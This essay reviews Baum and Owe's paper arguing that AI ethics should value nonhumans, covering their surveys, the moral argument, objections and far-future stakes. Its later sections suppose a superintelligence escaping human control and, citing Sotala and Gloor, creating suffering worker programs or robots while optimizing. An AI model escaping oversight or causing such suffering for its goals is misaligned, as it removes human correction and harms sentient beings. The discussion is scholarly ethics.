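# Baum and Owe's "From AI for people to AI for the world and the universe"

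## The paper and the human-centred AI ethics it criticizes

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Most work in the field focuses on how AI affects humans, including questions such as whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly or who is responsible for a medical system's mistakes. In the two-page paper *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* (2023), Seth Baum and Andrea Owe argue that this focus is too narrow and that AI should also benefit nonhumans for their own sake. "Nonhumans" here means everything other than humans that might matter morally: animals and other living things, ecosystems, lifeless environments, and perhaps AI systems themselves.

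Baum and Owe wrote the paper at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Baum is its executive director. Owe was a research associate, and a summary of her work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) describes her as an environmental and space ethicist. The word "universe" in the title is therefore meant literally. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Publications* page lists a chapter by Owe that argues for "ecocentric space expansion" and an earlier one by Baum on the ethics of outer space.

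*AI & Society* published the paper online on 23 February 2022, in its Open Forum section, and in print in April 2023. Baum and Owe wrote it for a special issue of 50 articles, *AI for People* (2023), and were objecting to the issue's own title. In the call for papers, *A special issue on "AI for People"*, the organizers wrote that technology "should respect the anthropocentric principle". They were contrasting people with technology, which should be "at the service of the people, not vice-versa". Although their wording sounds like the doctrine Baum and Owe reject, someone can agree with their point and still think that a whale matters for its own sake.

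### Intrinsic value and the views built on it

Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because it promotes something else of value. A peat bog has instrumental value for people, who benefit from the carbon it stores and the water it filters. It also has intrinsic value if its destruction would be a loss even when no human was worse off.

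Anthropocentrism is the view that only humans have intrinsic value. (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, in *Nonhuman Value*, call it *ethical* anthropocentrism.) Suppose a town drains a bog, builds a treatment plant to filter its water instead, and stores the carbon some other way. An anthropocentrist can say that nothing of value has been lost. An ecocentrist, who holds that ecosystems have intrinsic value, will say that the bog itself was valuable and is gone. Someone could also reject both views and hold that the frogs in the bog have intrinsic value but the bog does not.

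In practice, the two views often lead to the same recommendations. Owe and Baum (2021), in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions is generally good on either view. The views differ over certain species whose extinction would have little effect on human welfare, and which are worth protecting mainly on ecocentric grounds. A set of ethical principles that leaves out nonhumans may therefore still protect many of them incidentally.

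### Three frameworks, and what is wrong with them

Baum and Owe name three projects that aim to make AI serve human values. AI4People is a framework for "a good AI society" that Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. Four of its five principles come from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, requires that people be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it. "AI for humanity" comes from the title of a 2021 collection that Bertrand Braunschweig and Malik Ghallab edited. "Human-compatible AI" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's term, from a 2019 book, for machines that aim to satisfy human preferences and learn those preferences largely from human behaviour.

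Baum and Owe credit these projects with drawing attention to the ethical importance of AI and with insisting that it serve the public interest instead of the private interests of the companies and people who develop it. But they object that all three formulate AI ethics "exclusively in human terms".

The charge holds for Russell's project, since human preferences are its standard. For AI4People, "exclusively" is too strong, because Floridi and colleagues put "sustaining the planet" under beneficence, next to well-being and dignity. Owe and Baum found the same phrase in the guidelines of the European Union's expert group on AI and classed those guidelines as giving intrinsic value to nonhumans. By that reasoning AI4People deserves some credit too, though Floridi and colleagues may have meant the planet as a home for people.

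Baum and Owe then argue, very briefly, that AI should do good for the whole world and, as far as it can, for the rest of the universe. They point out that humans are animals and members of ecosystems, and that other species can also form preferences, feel pleasure and pain, or have lives worth living. Philosophers have defended the intrinsic value of all living beings, of ecosystems and even of lifeless environments. Some future AI might have such value too, especially a brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a brain. Baum and Owe consider each of these positions open to debate, but not the claim that at least some nonhumans have intrinsic value. They conclude that AI ethics should treat nonhumans as more than tools, which research on robot rights already does but most of the field, by their figures, does not. They argue that this matters in practice because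 training AI uses energy and materials, which harms nonhumans, while AI applied to global warming could help them. Machine learning might also pick up human biases against nonhumans. If a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, escaped human control, the value of the result could depend heavily on whether its designers had given nonhumans any weight. Baum and Owe want philosophers to include nonhumans in ethical principles and research, and to give initiatives names such as "AI for the world". They want computer scientists to develop techniques that let AI systems take account of nonhuman values, possibly through proxies, meaning people or procedures that represent those who cannot state their own interests. They end by expressing hope that the neglect of nonhumans may prove to be "a temporary oversight".

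### How often AI ethics mentions nonhumans

Baum and Owe rely on two surveys of their own as evidence that AI ethics overlooks nonhumans. The first, reported in a longer companion paper, *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe and Baum 2021), looked for attention to nonhumans in academic research, statements of ethical principles, and projects that build or apply AI. For the principles, they used 84 sets compiled by Anna Jobin and colleagues. For the projects, they used Baum's survey of 45 attempts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. They also went through two academic volumes chapter by chapter. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper reports how many items in each group showed no attention to nonhumans; the rest showed some.

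| Material surveyed | Total | Some attention to nonhumans |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 8 |
| Artificial general intelligence projects | 45 | 5 |
| Chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 6 |
| Chapters in the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 4 |

The first row matches the two-page paper, where Baum and Owe also give 8 of 84, but the chapter counts differ. The two-page paper cites the companion for 8 of 34 chapters addressing nonhumans, while the two volumes in the table add up to 10 of 61. Owe's own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has the same numbers as the table. Neither summary explains the difference. The figure 8 of 34 is exactly double the anthology's 4 of 17, which may be a clue or a coincidence. Baum and Owe gain nothing from the discrepancy, whichever figure is right. Since 8 of 34 is 24 per cent and 10 of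 61 is 16 per cent, they understated their case if the table is correct.

Baum and Owe also left out the most striking result. All the dedicated attention to nonhumans that they found in the 61 chapters went to the moral status of AI itself, and none went to animals or ecosystems. The chapters come from two of the field's standard collections, which include whole chapters on whether a machine could have rights but none on what machines do to animals.

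The second survey covers writing on AI and sustainability, where one would expect the natural world to get more attention. Between 16 and 21 September 2021, Owe and Baum searched Google Scholar for "sustainability" with "artificial intelligence" and then with "AI". The searches returned about 229,000 and 1.49 million results. Owe and Baum took the first ten pages of each, 200 results in total, because later results were repetitive and less relevant. Removing duplicates left 153. They could not access 11 of these, and they discarded another 60 that had too little to do with both AI and sustainability. For most of the remaining 82, they read the abstract and introduction and skimmed the rest for passages on sustainability. They wanted to know what each publication treated as intrinsically valuable, over what period, and how much effort it called for.

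Of the 82 publications, 56 gave intrinsic value only to humans, 10 also gave it to nonhumans, and 16 were too unclear to classify. Even if all 16 unclear publications belonged with the 10, the humans-only group would still make up about two thirds of the total. Environmental sustainability was the subject of 66 of the 82 publications, so most of the writers had occasion to mention nature.

The figures for principles and chapters show whether nonhumans were mentioned at all, while the sustainability figures show whether the writers valued nonhumans for their own sake. The second standard is harder to meet and harder to judge. Owe and Baum took a European Commission statement on AI that refers to "the basic preconditions for life on our planet" as concern for all life for its own sake, but it could equally be read as concern for the conditions that people depend on. They classed a document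 from the engineers' association IEEE as valuing only humans, even though it mentions "environmental well-being", because the rest of the passage focuses on human benefit. They put another author in the same group for using the 1987 Brundtland Report's definition of sustainable development, which refers to the needs of present and future generations.

These readings are reasonable, but they depend on interpretation. Owe and Baum acknowledge that they often had to parse ambiguous phrases, and they do not report checking one person's classifications against another's. They also make an arithmetic error in a smaller count, where they divide the 11 sets of AI ethics principles that mention sustainability into 3 that valued only humans, 5 that also valued nonhumans and 5 that were ambiguous, which makes 13. Finally, the first ten pages of a Google Scholar search reflect what a researcher is likely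 to come across and are not a random sample of the literature.

The more serious difficulty is that people who don't mention nonhumans may still value them. Someone who writes a chapter on bias in bank lending may care a great deal about animals and see no reason to bring them up. In her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Owe says that a person can fail to give nonhumans moral consideration either by denying their intrinsic value or by neglecting to recognize it. Silence counts as a failure on that definition, and the surveys are good evidence that the field was mostly silent. But they are poor evidence of what its members believe, and the remedy depends on those beliefs. If people in AI ethics had simply not thought about nonhumans, a two-page reminder and a better name might do a lot of good. If they had concluded that only humans matter, or that animals are a job for some other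 field, a reminder will not change their minds. Baum and Owe assume the first explanation when they call the omission an oversight, but their counts are consistent with both.

Other researchers noticed the same gap. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) lists the only five AI ethics papers that, to its authors' knowledge, argued for extending the field and took animals into account. One is the companion paper by Owe and Baum. In *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026) finds that discussions of AI ethics still largely ignore animals as morally relevant individuals, although animal ethicists increasingly see animals as having a stake in AI.

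### Reception

The closest thing to a response came from within the special issue. In their guest editors' introduction, *The future of ethics in AI*, Trotta, Ziosi and Lomonaco (2023) propose "AI for People and the World" as a topic for future discussion and explain it as an expansion to the world and the universe. They do not name Baum and Owe. Earlier, they mention work on the implications of AI "for the entire world and beyond", then immediately advise that AI should be "aligned with human values", the formula Baum and Owe had found too narrow. *Beyond regulatory ethics* (Gill, 2023), the journal's own editorial for the issue, mentions neither the paper nor nonhumans.

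There is no known published reply to the paper. Its longer companion on moral consideration is easier to trace in other people's work, as one might expect, since it contains the survey and the fuller argument, and anyone who wants a figure for the neglect of nonhumans will look there. Coghlan and Parker's 2023 framework for the harms that AI can do to animals cites the companion among the works that had begun to correct this neglect.

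## The argument that nonhumans matter for their own sake

Baum and Owe give the moral argument a single paragraph and do not set it out formally. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Humans are part of nature: they are animals, and members of ecosystems.
2. Humans matter because they can form preferences, feel pleasure and pain, or have a life worth living, and the same is true of some other beings.
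3. An attribute that gives intrinsic value to a human gives it to any other being that has the attribute.
4. So some nonhumans have intrinsic value.
5. AI ethics should take account of everything with intrinsic value that AI affects.
6. So AI ethics should take account of nonhumans for their own sake.

Almost anyone will grant the first step, that humans are part of nature, but it gives very little support to the claim that nonhumans matter for their own sake, since tapeworms and landslides are part of nature too. At most it removes one excuse for treating humans as a special case. Baum and Owe go further than biology when they add that humans "are not supernatural". A Christian who accepts evolution and also believes that God made humans in his own image will disagree, and zoology cannot show that she is wrong.

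The second step combines a claim about animals with a claim about ethics. The claim about animals is secure for many species. Owe and colleagues report some scientific consensus that vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) have experiences that feel good or bad. The evidence for simpler animals is harder to interpret. Hermit crabs trade off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of their shell, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch takes as a sign that they weigh potential losses. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, presumably without feeling anything. Doubts about crabs don't weaken the argument, though, because one nonhuman species with good or bad experiences is enough.

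The ethical claim is that these attributes are the ones that matter. Kant and his followers would name rationality or self-consciousness instead. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) reply first by appealing to the intuition that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, whereas smashing a computer wrongs, at most, its owner. They also argue that some people with severe mental impairments are not rational either, and surely matter for their own sake. The second reply is hard to answer, because a Kantian who wants to count those people and leave out dogs needs some reason other than rationality, and the obvious one is that the people are human.

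That reason conflicts with the third step, which Baum and Owe leave unstated in the two-page paper. Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, states it in her summary of the longer companion paper, where she calls it "very arguably" an unfair bias to value something in humans but not the same thing in nonhumans. People who defend the bias often compare it to family loyalty. Few of us blame parents for putting their own children first, but parents don't usually believe that other people's children are worthless. Loyalty to one's own species might justify giving humans more weight than other animals. An anthropocentrist has to defend giving other animals no weight at all, and it is much harder to see how loyalty could justify that.

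Some philosophers doubt that a being's attributes are what give it moral standing. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) defend a relational approach, which looks to interactions, relationships and context instead. Owe and colleagues take an example from the pair's earlier work: a person may care little about "pork", more about "a pig", and more again about a pig called Wilbur. A relationalist can see moral standing taking shape here, but anyone who accepts the third step will see a mistake about pigs, since the animal feels the same pain whatever people call it. Coeckelbergh wrote *Nonhuman Value* with Owe and Baum, so he shares their rejection of anthropocentrism, but he doubts a premise they use to reach it. However, if a pig's standing depends on how people relate to it, a pig that nobody has met may have none, and moral standing again centres on humans. Owe and colleagues allow that existing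 relational work can be read as giving nonhumans only extrinsic value, meaning value for some reason other than their own sake.

The fifth step needs a small qualification, because guidelines on AI for children or hospital patients can reasonably leave animals out, as Coghlan and colleagues accept. If the fourth step is true, principles for AI in general cannot reasonably do so.

Baum and Owe say the fourth step "should not be up for debate". Owe and Baum described it better in their earlier sustainability paper, where they said that no ethical principle commands universal consensus and that a reader could reject their position by taking a different view of the principles beneath it. The step is very modest, since it would be true if even one chimpanzee mattered for its own sake, and many people already accept it. In a study of Swedish adults that Owe and colleagues cite, only 4 per cent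 gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, and 49.3 per cent valued it as much as human welfare. Yet in the same survey article, Owe and colleagues describe ethical anthropocentrism as "commonplace". These can both be true if people profess more concern for animals than they act on. Baum and Owe still need to convince people who deny the third step, and declaring the matter closed gives those people no reason to change their minds.

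### Which nonhumans count

The attributes in the second step all belong to beings that can feel or want something. The argument therefore works best for sentient animals, those whose experiences can feel good or bad, and it does not cover ecosystems or mountains without further premises. People who limit moral concern to sentient beings usually start from Jeremy Bentham, who asked of animals "can they suffer?"

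In a 1986 book, Paul Taylor made being alive the test for whether something matters for its own sake. He argued that each organism pursues its own good in its own way, so a person can harm a tree by thwarting that good even though the tree feels nothing. Taylor also held that all living things have equal value. Critics object that nobody can live by this view, since eating requires exploiting other organisms, and that it gives one of a million members of a species the same value as the last survivor.

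Holmes Rolston valued wholes as well as individuals. He observed that genes drive individuals to sacrifice themselves in reproducing their kind, and inferred that a species has something like interests of its own. He and other ecocentrists also value ecosystems, because no creature survives without one. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, derided this kind of view as "environmental fascism" because it seemed to sacrifice individuals to the whole. Ecocentrists answer that they can value a forest and still value the deer in it. They also deny being hostile to humans, although *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (Jebari and Sandberg, 2022) reports that a few of them would welcome an irreversible collapse of industrial civilization.

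Tony Milligan thinks even a concern for all life is too narrow. He objects to "life bias" and argues that lifeless places, particularly beyond Earth, can be remarkable in ways that matter morally. Rolston had said something similar about volcanoes and geysers, which are always changing and have a history of their own.

Artifacts raise a different problem. Baum and Owe cite Anders Sandberg's work on brain emulations, and an emulation that reproduced a brain closely enough to feel pain would satisfy the second step as well as any animal does. This requires no new theory of value, but it assumes that running the right computations is enough for feeling, which remains unsettled. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, suggest that living organisms, species and ecosystems may all have artificial counterparts too. Whether these would count depends on why the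 natural ones do. A computer-based organism that strove to keep itself going might have value on Taylor's grounds, but it would have none if value depends on being wild and free of human interference.

Owe and colleagues coin "omnism" for the view that more or less everything has intrinsic value. One of their examples is Luciano Floridi, who argued in 2002 that there may be no good reason to deny intrinsic value to anything that holds information, and that everything holds some. Floridi was also the lead author of AI4People, so at least one of the people Baum and Owe criticize had already defended a more generous view of nonhumans than theirs.

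To support the wider views, Baum and Owe would need more than an appeal to attributes that humans share, because these views value things such as biodiversity, which no individual human has. Owe's summary refers to "compelling arguments" for valuing such things. A year later, in *Nonhuman Value*, she and her co-authors reported that philosophers who had analysed the arguments for biodiversity found them weak.

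### Cats, birds and a poison trap

In the sustainability paper, Owe and Baum say they disagree about which nonhumans have intrinsic value and agree only that some do. They also leave aside how to weigh nonhumans against humans, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says the companion paper does the same. Leaving these questions open is a sensible way to keep allies together, but it has a drawback, which a hypothetical case will show.

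Suppose sailors brought cats to an island a century ago. There are now 2,000 of them, and they are eating the last 300 birds of a ground-nesting species found nowhere else. A conservation agency proposes to install traps that use AI to recognize cats and poison them. Similar traps already exist. Coghlan and colleagues warn that the poison often causes extreme suffering, and that a trap may misidentify and kill an animal from a protected species.

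Someone who counts only sentient animals, and who adds up their suffering, would compare the suffering of poisoned cats with that of the birds cats kill. Either could be greater. That these are the last 300 birds doesn't directly affect the sum, because a rare bird feels no more pain than a common one. A believer in animal rights may refuse to add up suffering at all. Taylor's followers would count each cat and each bird equally, and their duty to leave wild creatures alone is a reason against the traps, although people caused the problem by bringing the cats. Rolston's followers have the clearest reason to install the traps, since there are plenty of cats elsewhere and an extinct species is irreplaceable. Milligan's view doesn't help decide the case, because the rocks are in no danger.

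Whoever sets the trap's detection threshold is also choosing between these views, knowingly or not. If the trap releases poison only when its software rates an animal as almost certainly a cat, many cats will escape. If the agency lowers the threshold, the trap will poison more of the island's other animals. An ecocentrist can accept some native rat deaths if the population holds up, but someone who cares about individual animals has to count every one.

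Baum and Owe propose that AI should enhance the wellbeing and flourishing of "all sentient life and the natural environment". On this island an engineer cannot enhance both, but the principle still rules out ignoring the cats' suffering. If a slightly more expensive poison would kill the cats in minutes instead of hours, anyone who gives weight to their suffering has a reason to pay for it, while an anthropocentrist has one only if the cruelty affects people.

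### Objections to counting animals

None of the writers in the rest of this section was replying to Baum and Owe's two-page paper. Coghlan and colleagues cite only the longer companion, and they have the narrower aim of getting AI ethics guidelines to recognize sentient animals. But Baum and Owe would also have to answer the five objections that Coghlan and colleagues address.

AI can help or harm many animals, contrary to the objection that it hardly affects them. Coghlan and colleagues point out that sensors can monitor large numbers of farm animals around the clock for coughing or lameness, which no farmer could do, and that the same automation could help owners confine animals more tightly. Animals also suffered and died in the development of Neuralink's brain implant. Laws against cruelty already apply to harm done with software, as a sceptic might point out, but much intensive farming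 is legal.

Coghlan and colleagues offer two arguments, besides animals' intrinsic value, against the view that humans owe animals nothing. The first is that humans have special duties to animals that depend on them, such as pets and livestock. The second is that harming animals can harm humans, for example when crowded farms help new diseases spread. The second argument could persuade an anthropocentrist to treat pigs better, but it doesn't support Baum and Owe's view that pigs matter even when no human gains.

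A more common attitude is that animals matter a little but humans nearly always come first. The philosopher Mary Midgley called this "relative dismissal" and thought it rested partly on picturing compassion as a scarce fluid that people must ration. Coghlan and colleagues add that early campaigners for animals also fought for the rights of women and children, and that human and animal interests often coincide, as when AI speeds up the development of plant-based meat. This is true, but the objection concerns cases where interests conflict. For those cases, they say that a sentient animal's interests weigh substantially more than those of a non-sentient one, such as a jellyfish (assuming jellyfish feel nothing), and that animals and humans need not have equal value. Neither they nor Baum and Owe give a scale for comparing the interests of different species.

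Coghlan and colleagues argue that widespread disagreement about how to treat animals does not call for neutrality, because a minority can be right about morality and respect for other people's beliefs does not require silence when someone stands to suffer serious harm. They still leave considerable room for debate, conceding that the writers of a guideline may choose a moderate position over a stronger and more correct one if more people will support it.

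The fifth and last objection is that voluntary guidelines achieve nothing, or even give companies an easy way to look ethical and avoid regulation. Coghlan and colleagues take this seriously, citing a study in which ethical guidance had no immediate influence on how engineers and students answered questions about technology. They reply that people overlook animals so easily that any public reminder is worth having, and that later laws sometimes take their content from voluntary codes. Both points are plausible, but they support including animals in guidelines only as a first step.

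One can also defend a human-centred ethics without dismissing the rest of nature. In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, published in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, Battaglia (2026) compares the idea of the human in AI ethics and environmental ethics, and aims at a "critically human-centered" approach to both technological and ecological problems. AI ethics usually contrasts humans with technology, as the special issue's call for papers does, while environmental ethics contrasts them with other species and ecosystems. Baum and Owe object only to an ethics that excludes those species and ecosystems.

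### Would humans still come first?

Baum and Owe should worry most about an objection from people who take nonhumans seriously. In a review of three recent books, by Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that familiar principles about consciousness could make humans a much lower priority. Suppose that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's 10<sup>19</sup> or so insects would then matter as much as 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) humans, more than a thousand times the actual human population of about eight billion. Even if the assumption about insects has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, the expected ratio is still more than a hundred to one.

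A parallel argument for AI rests on mental capacities rather than numbers. Many philosophers think that humans have rights because they can consciously deliberate about what to do. If future AI systems can do this at least as well as humans, they deserve at least equal rights. And if humans matter more than ants because their minds are more sophisticated, a machine with a still more sophisticated mind might matter more than a human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that humans alone have passed the one threshold that matters most.

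Owe and Baum say little about how to weigh humans against other entities. In the sustainability paper they allow that there can be legitimate reasons to value a human more, for example because a human can have "a longer and richer life than a spider". But an AI system might have a longer and richer life than a human, in which case the same reason would favor valuing the AI system more.

The six steps don't commit Baum and Owe to putting insects first. A being's intrinsic value need not be proportional to its feelings, and one can deny that ten million small interests add up to a large one. But in the same sustainability paper they say they would prefer to optimize intrinsic value over the long term, which is hard to do without adding value up.

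Sebo accepts much of the reasoning about insects but softens it in several ways. He says that people can have stronger duties to those they are close to or have harmed, and that they should look for policies that help both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. He adds that many insects die very young, so a world with more of them might not contain more happiness, and that humans may be useful as caretakers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that most of this depends on circumstances that could change. Sebo himself thinks that humans might one day have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans. His suggestions also leave it unclear whether to save a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants from a runaway trolley.

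In the 2025 preprint of their review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong took no stand on whether to accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles behind it. In the published version, they say they disagree. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, and the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this. Baum and Owe could agree with either and keep their fourth step, because an ant can matter for its own sake even if a human always takes priority over it. To agree with the second, though, they would have to explain why a large enough number of ants would not together matter more than a human.

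## Superintelligence, the far future and value across the universe

Baum and Owe make their largest claim in a single sentence of their two-page paper. If AI leads to a runaway superintelligence, "with humanity no longer in control", they write, the value of the outcome "could be highly sensitive" to whether the AI's design includes the intrinsic value of nonhumans. They conclude that continued neglect of nonhumans could mean losing "a large and potentially astronomical amount of moral value". They cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the scenario but don't explain why the outcome would be so sensitive to the design.

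The likely reason is that nobody could correct the omission afterwards. Laws, customers and public opinion now limit somewhat how people treat animals, and those limits can become stricter. None of them would constrain a superintelligence that had taken over the world. If it cared only about humans, the welfare of nonhumans would depend on what happened to suit humans, possibly for as long as the AI lasted.

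The claim also requires that the designers lose control of the AI and that it still acts on roughly the values they intended. These two conditions don't obviously go together. If the AI didn't keep those values, it would hardly matter whether the designers had meant to include whales. Both conditions could hold, and some designers might even want them to, but this is a narrower case than "runaway superintelligence" suggests.

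In their paper on environmental ethics, Baum and Owe admit that "if" may be "doing a lot of work" when people discuss such advanced AI. They reply that any nonzero chance of it would be exceptionally significant. Such AI is probably less hypothetical now. In March 2026, Simon Eckerström Liedholm of the research group Wild Animal Initiative cited a forecast on the website Metaculus of even odds of a general AI system by 2032. However, such a system might not be superintelligent or escape human control.

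### How small a weight could decide

Suppose, as an illustration, that a superintelligence can bring about either of two futures. Future A is worth 100 to humans and −400 to nonhumans. Future B is worth 95 to humans and +50 to nonhumans. An AI that counts only humans picks A. If it also counts the value to nonhumans, multiplied by a weight *w*, then A scores 100 − 400*w* and B scores 95 + 50*w*, so it picks B whenever *w* is greater than 1/90.

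The threshold is what humans lose by choosing B (5) divided by what nonhumans gain (450), or 1/90. When humans have little to lose and nonhumans have much to gain, very slight concern for nonhumans is enough. Even someone who shows the "relative dismissal" of animals that Coghlan and colleagues discuss, and gives nonhumans a fiftieth of the weight of humans, would choose B. That person would therefore have good reason to want a superintelligence to take nonhumans into account.

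The example assumes that pairs of futures like this exist. If the best future for humans were also the best for nonhumans, an AI that served only humans would choose it anyway. If B were worth only 50 to humans, the threshold would rise to 1/9. The example also assumes that value to both groups can be measured on a common scale, without which a weight of 1/90 has no definite meaning.

Eckerström Liedholm puts the chance that general AI goes well for animals, given that it goes well for humans, at about 30 per cent. He expects a successful AI to have roughly the values of an average person today, who tolerates factory farming, and he worries that those values could become permanent. But his definitions lower the figure. Things go well for humans if they are no worse off than now, whereas animals must be clearly better off than now and have more good experiences than bad. A future exactly like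 the present would therefore count as going well only for humans. He calls the number a best guess, and the reasoning behind it is more useful than the number itself.

### Equal value at every time

The word "astronomical" comes from counting value over a very long future. In their sustainability paper, Owe and Baum start from a principle of equality across time: a person has the same intrinsic value whether they live in 2021, 2151 or 22021. They defend it with a thought experiment about people who don't know when they will live, and so would find it fair to value every period equally. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that people concerned with the long-term future should care how it goes for all sentient beings, not only humans and their descendants.

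Equality across time is hard to deny, but Owe and Baum's claim that the distant future offers "astronomically large opportunities for advancing intrinsic value" also assumes that it is good to create additional beings of value. The people in the thought experiment already know that they will exist at some time, so their choice can't settle how many others should. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe a common intuition that it matters more to help people who exist than to create happy new ones. Someone with that intuition can value a whale in 22021 as much as a whale today without seeing any loss in a universe that never contains trillions of whales.

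The Sun is gradually warming and expanding, and will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. After that, anything that came from Earth can survive only in space, and Baum and Owe think it will need an advanced technological civilization to get there. Human civilization is the only candidate at present. If people never settle in space, forests and whales will eventually die out too, so an ecocentrist has the same reason as an anthropocentrist to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and severe global warming.

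Owe and Baum distinguish sustaining something, or keeping it going in at least a minimal form, from optimizing it, or making it as good as it can be. They prefer optimizing. A society could sustain itself forever at subsistence level and still waste an enormous opportunity. People need only a small settlement in space to sustain life from Earth, as long as they establish it before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Optimizing would require them to expand sooner and much further, to fill the universe with whatever has intrinsic value.

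The agreement about survival holds only if nonhumans benefit from surviving, and some people who care about animals doubt this. According to a summary posted in the discussion thread *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), Jim Buhler argued that saving humans also preserves factory farming, and that nobody has good reason to assume that work on AI safety helps animals. Someone who believes that most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment might also see little reason to help them outlast the Sun.

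### What should fill the universe

If the aim is to fill the universe, Baum and Owe say, anthropocentrism would mean expanding human populations, while non-anthropocentrism would mean expanding "something else". They don't specify what, because they disagree about which nonhumans have intrinsic value.

Owe (2022) gives her own, ecocentrist answer in *Greening the Universe*. She most values Earth's ecosphere, the whole system of living things and their surroundings, together with its continuing evolution. She also believes individual organisms have intrinsic value. She imagines a universe of "weird and beautiful Earths", all descended from life on this planet but each distinct.

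Sending microbes to other planets might be enough to sustain life, but Owe wants a diversity of life to flourish, which takes large and complex environments. People could create these by terraforming, which means altering a planet until organisms from Earth can live on it, or by building Earth-like habitats from scratch. Built habitats might require less adaptation from living things and disturb fewer existing planets, and habitats that can move may be safer. Even with terraforming, Owe would leave billions of planets as they are. But she puts nature from Earth ahead of nature elsewhere when they conflict. A philosopher such as Milligan, who finds moral value in lifeless places, might disagree with that priority.

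Someone who values only pleasure might prefer a universe without forests. Sotala and Gloor discuss the possibility of civilizations building computers to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Owe responds to such visions by appealing to diversity, asking how a future with one form of being could be better than one with trillions. A hedonist would say that the future with one form is better if that form is happier.

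All these futures give intrinsic value to nonhumans, and supporters of each might regard the others as a terrible waste. In a summary of the longer companion paper that she wrote at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Owe warns that even the best-designed general AI could be "catastrophic for some nonhumans" if its designers built it to advance the interests of humans "or other nonhumans". The last three words mean that a superintelligence could take nonhumans fully into account and still cause a disaster, because it considered the wrong ones or ranked them badly. Baum and Owe's two-page paper addresses only whether designers include nonhumans at all.

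### Spreading life and spreading suffering

Owe says very little about suffering. She lists minimizing it among the challenges of reproducing Earth, alongside collecting seeds and DNA, and says in a footnote that a future in which nature merges with technology could "also entail utter horror". Anyone who cares mainly about individual animals will think suffering deserves more attention than she gives it.

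Many animals have far more young than can survive. In a stable population of frogs, a pair that lays thousands of eggs has on average two offspring that live to breed, and most of the rest die early from hunger, disease or predators. If those deaths hurt, a faithful copy of Earth's ecosystems would include the pain. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, thinks suffering may well predominate in most wild animals' lives, and warns that people could spread it through the universe by terraforming planets or seeding them with life. They could even do so by accident, if microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft reached another planet and their descendants evolved to feel pain.

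Eckerström Liedholm is less sure about wild animals, and thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that their lives are bad overall. But he points out that the risk is lopsided for anyone who prioritizes reducing suffering, because the number of animals on Earth cannot fall below zero, while an indifferent AI could seed a very large number of planets with life.

Sotala and Gloor use the term "suffering risk" for the possibility of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. One cause they describe supports Baum and Owe's argument. A superintelligence that cared only about humans might create vast numbers of worker programs and be indifferent to whether they suffered. It might even make them able to feel pain, since evolution's reliance on pain suggests that this could be the simplest way to steer behaviour. This inference is shaky, because an engineer, unlike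 evolution, doesn't have to build on existing nervous systems. A superintelligence might also simulate the history of life for research, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

Another of the causes of suffering that Sotala and Gloor describe is awkward for Baum and Owe, because it involves a superintelligence that counts the pleasure and pain of every sentient being and tries to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might use robots that suffer, if designing painless ones would take longer. It would count the robots' pain but judge that the lives gained outweighed it. Baum and Owe propose giving weight to nonhumans, which counters indifference to them, but the suffering in this case comes from optimizing,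 which they also recommend.

### Choosing now or later

All this may be too uncertain to guide AI design. Nobody knows whether simulated animals would feel anything, or how an AI would interpret its instructions after ten thousand years. Eckerström Liedholm argues that if pleasure and pain count equally, and we have no idea which predominates in animals' lives, then changing the number of animals makes no difference to the expected total. We couldn't say whether it would be better for an AI to seed one planet or a million. He takes this as a reason to find out which predominates, and to avoid fixing the decision too early.

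Leaving nonhumans out gives them a weight of exactly zero, which is not a cautious response to the uncertainty. Keeping several options open is more cautious, and Owe partly agrees. She doubts that people today can identify everything that will matter in the far future, offers ecocentrism as a starting point, and defends expansion into space as a way of "keeping the door open". But a superintelligence that set out to fill the galaxy with the best possible ecosystems would rule out most other uses of it. If ecocentrism turned out to be wrong, the mistake would be enormous and perhaps irreversible.

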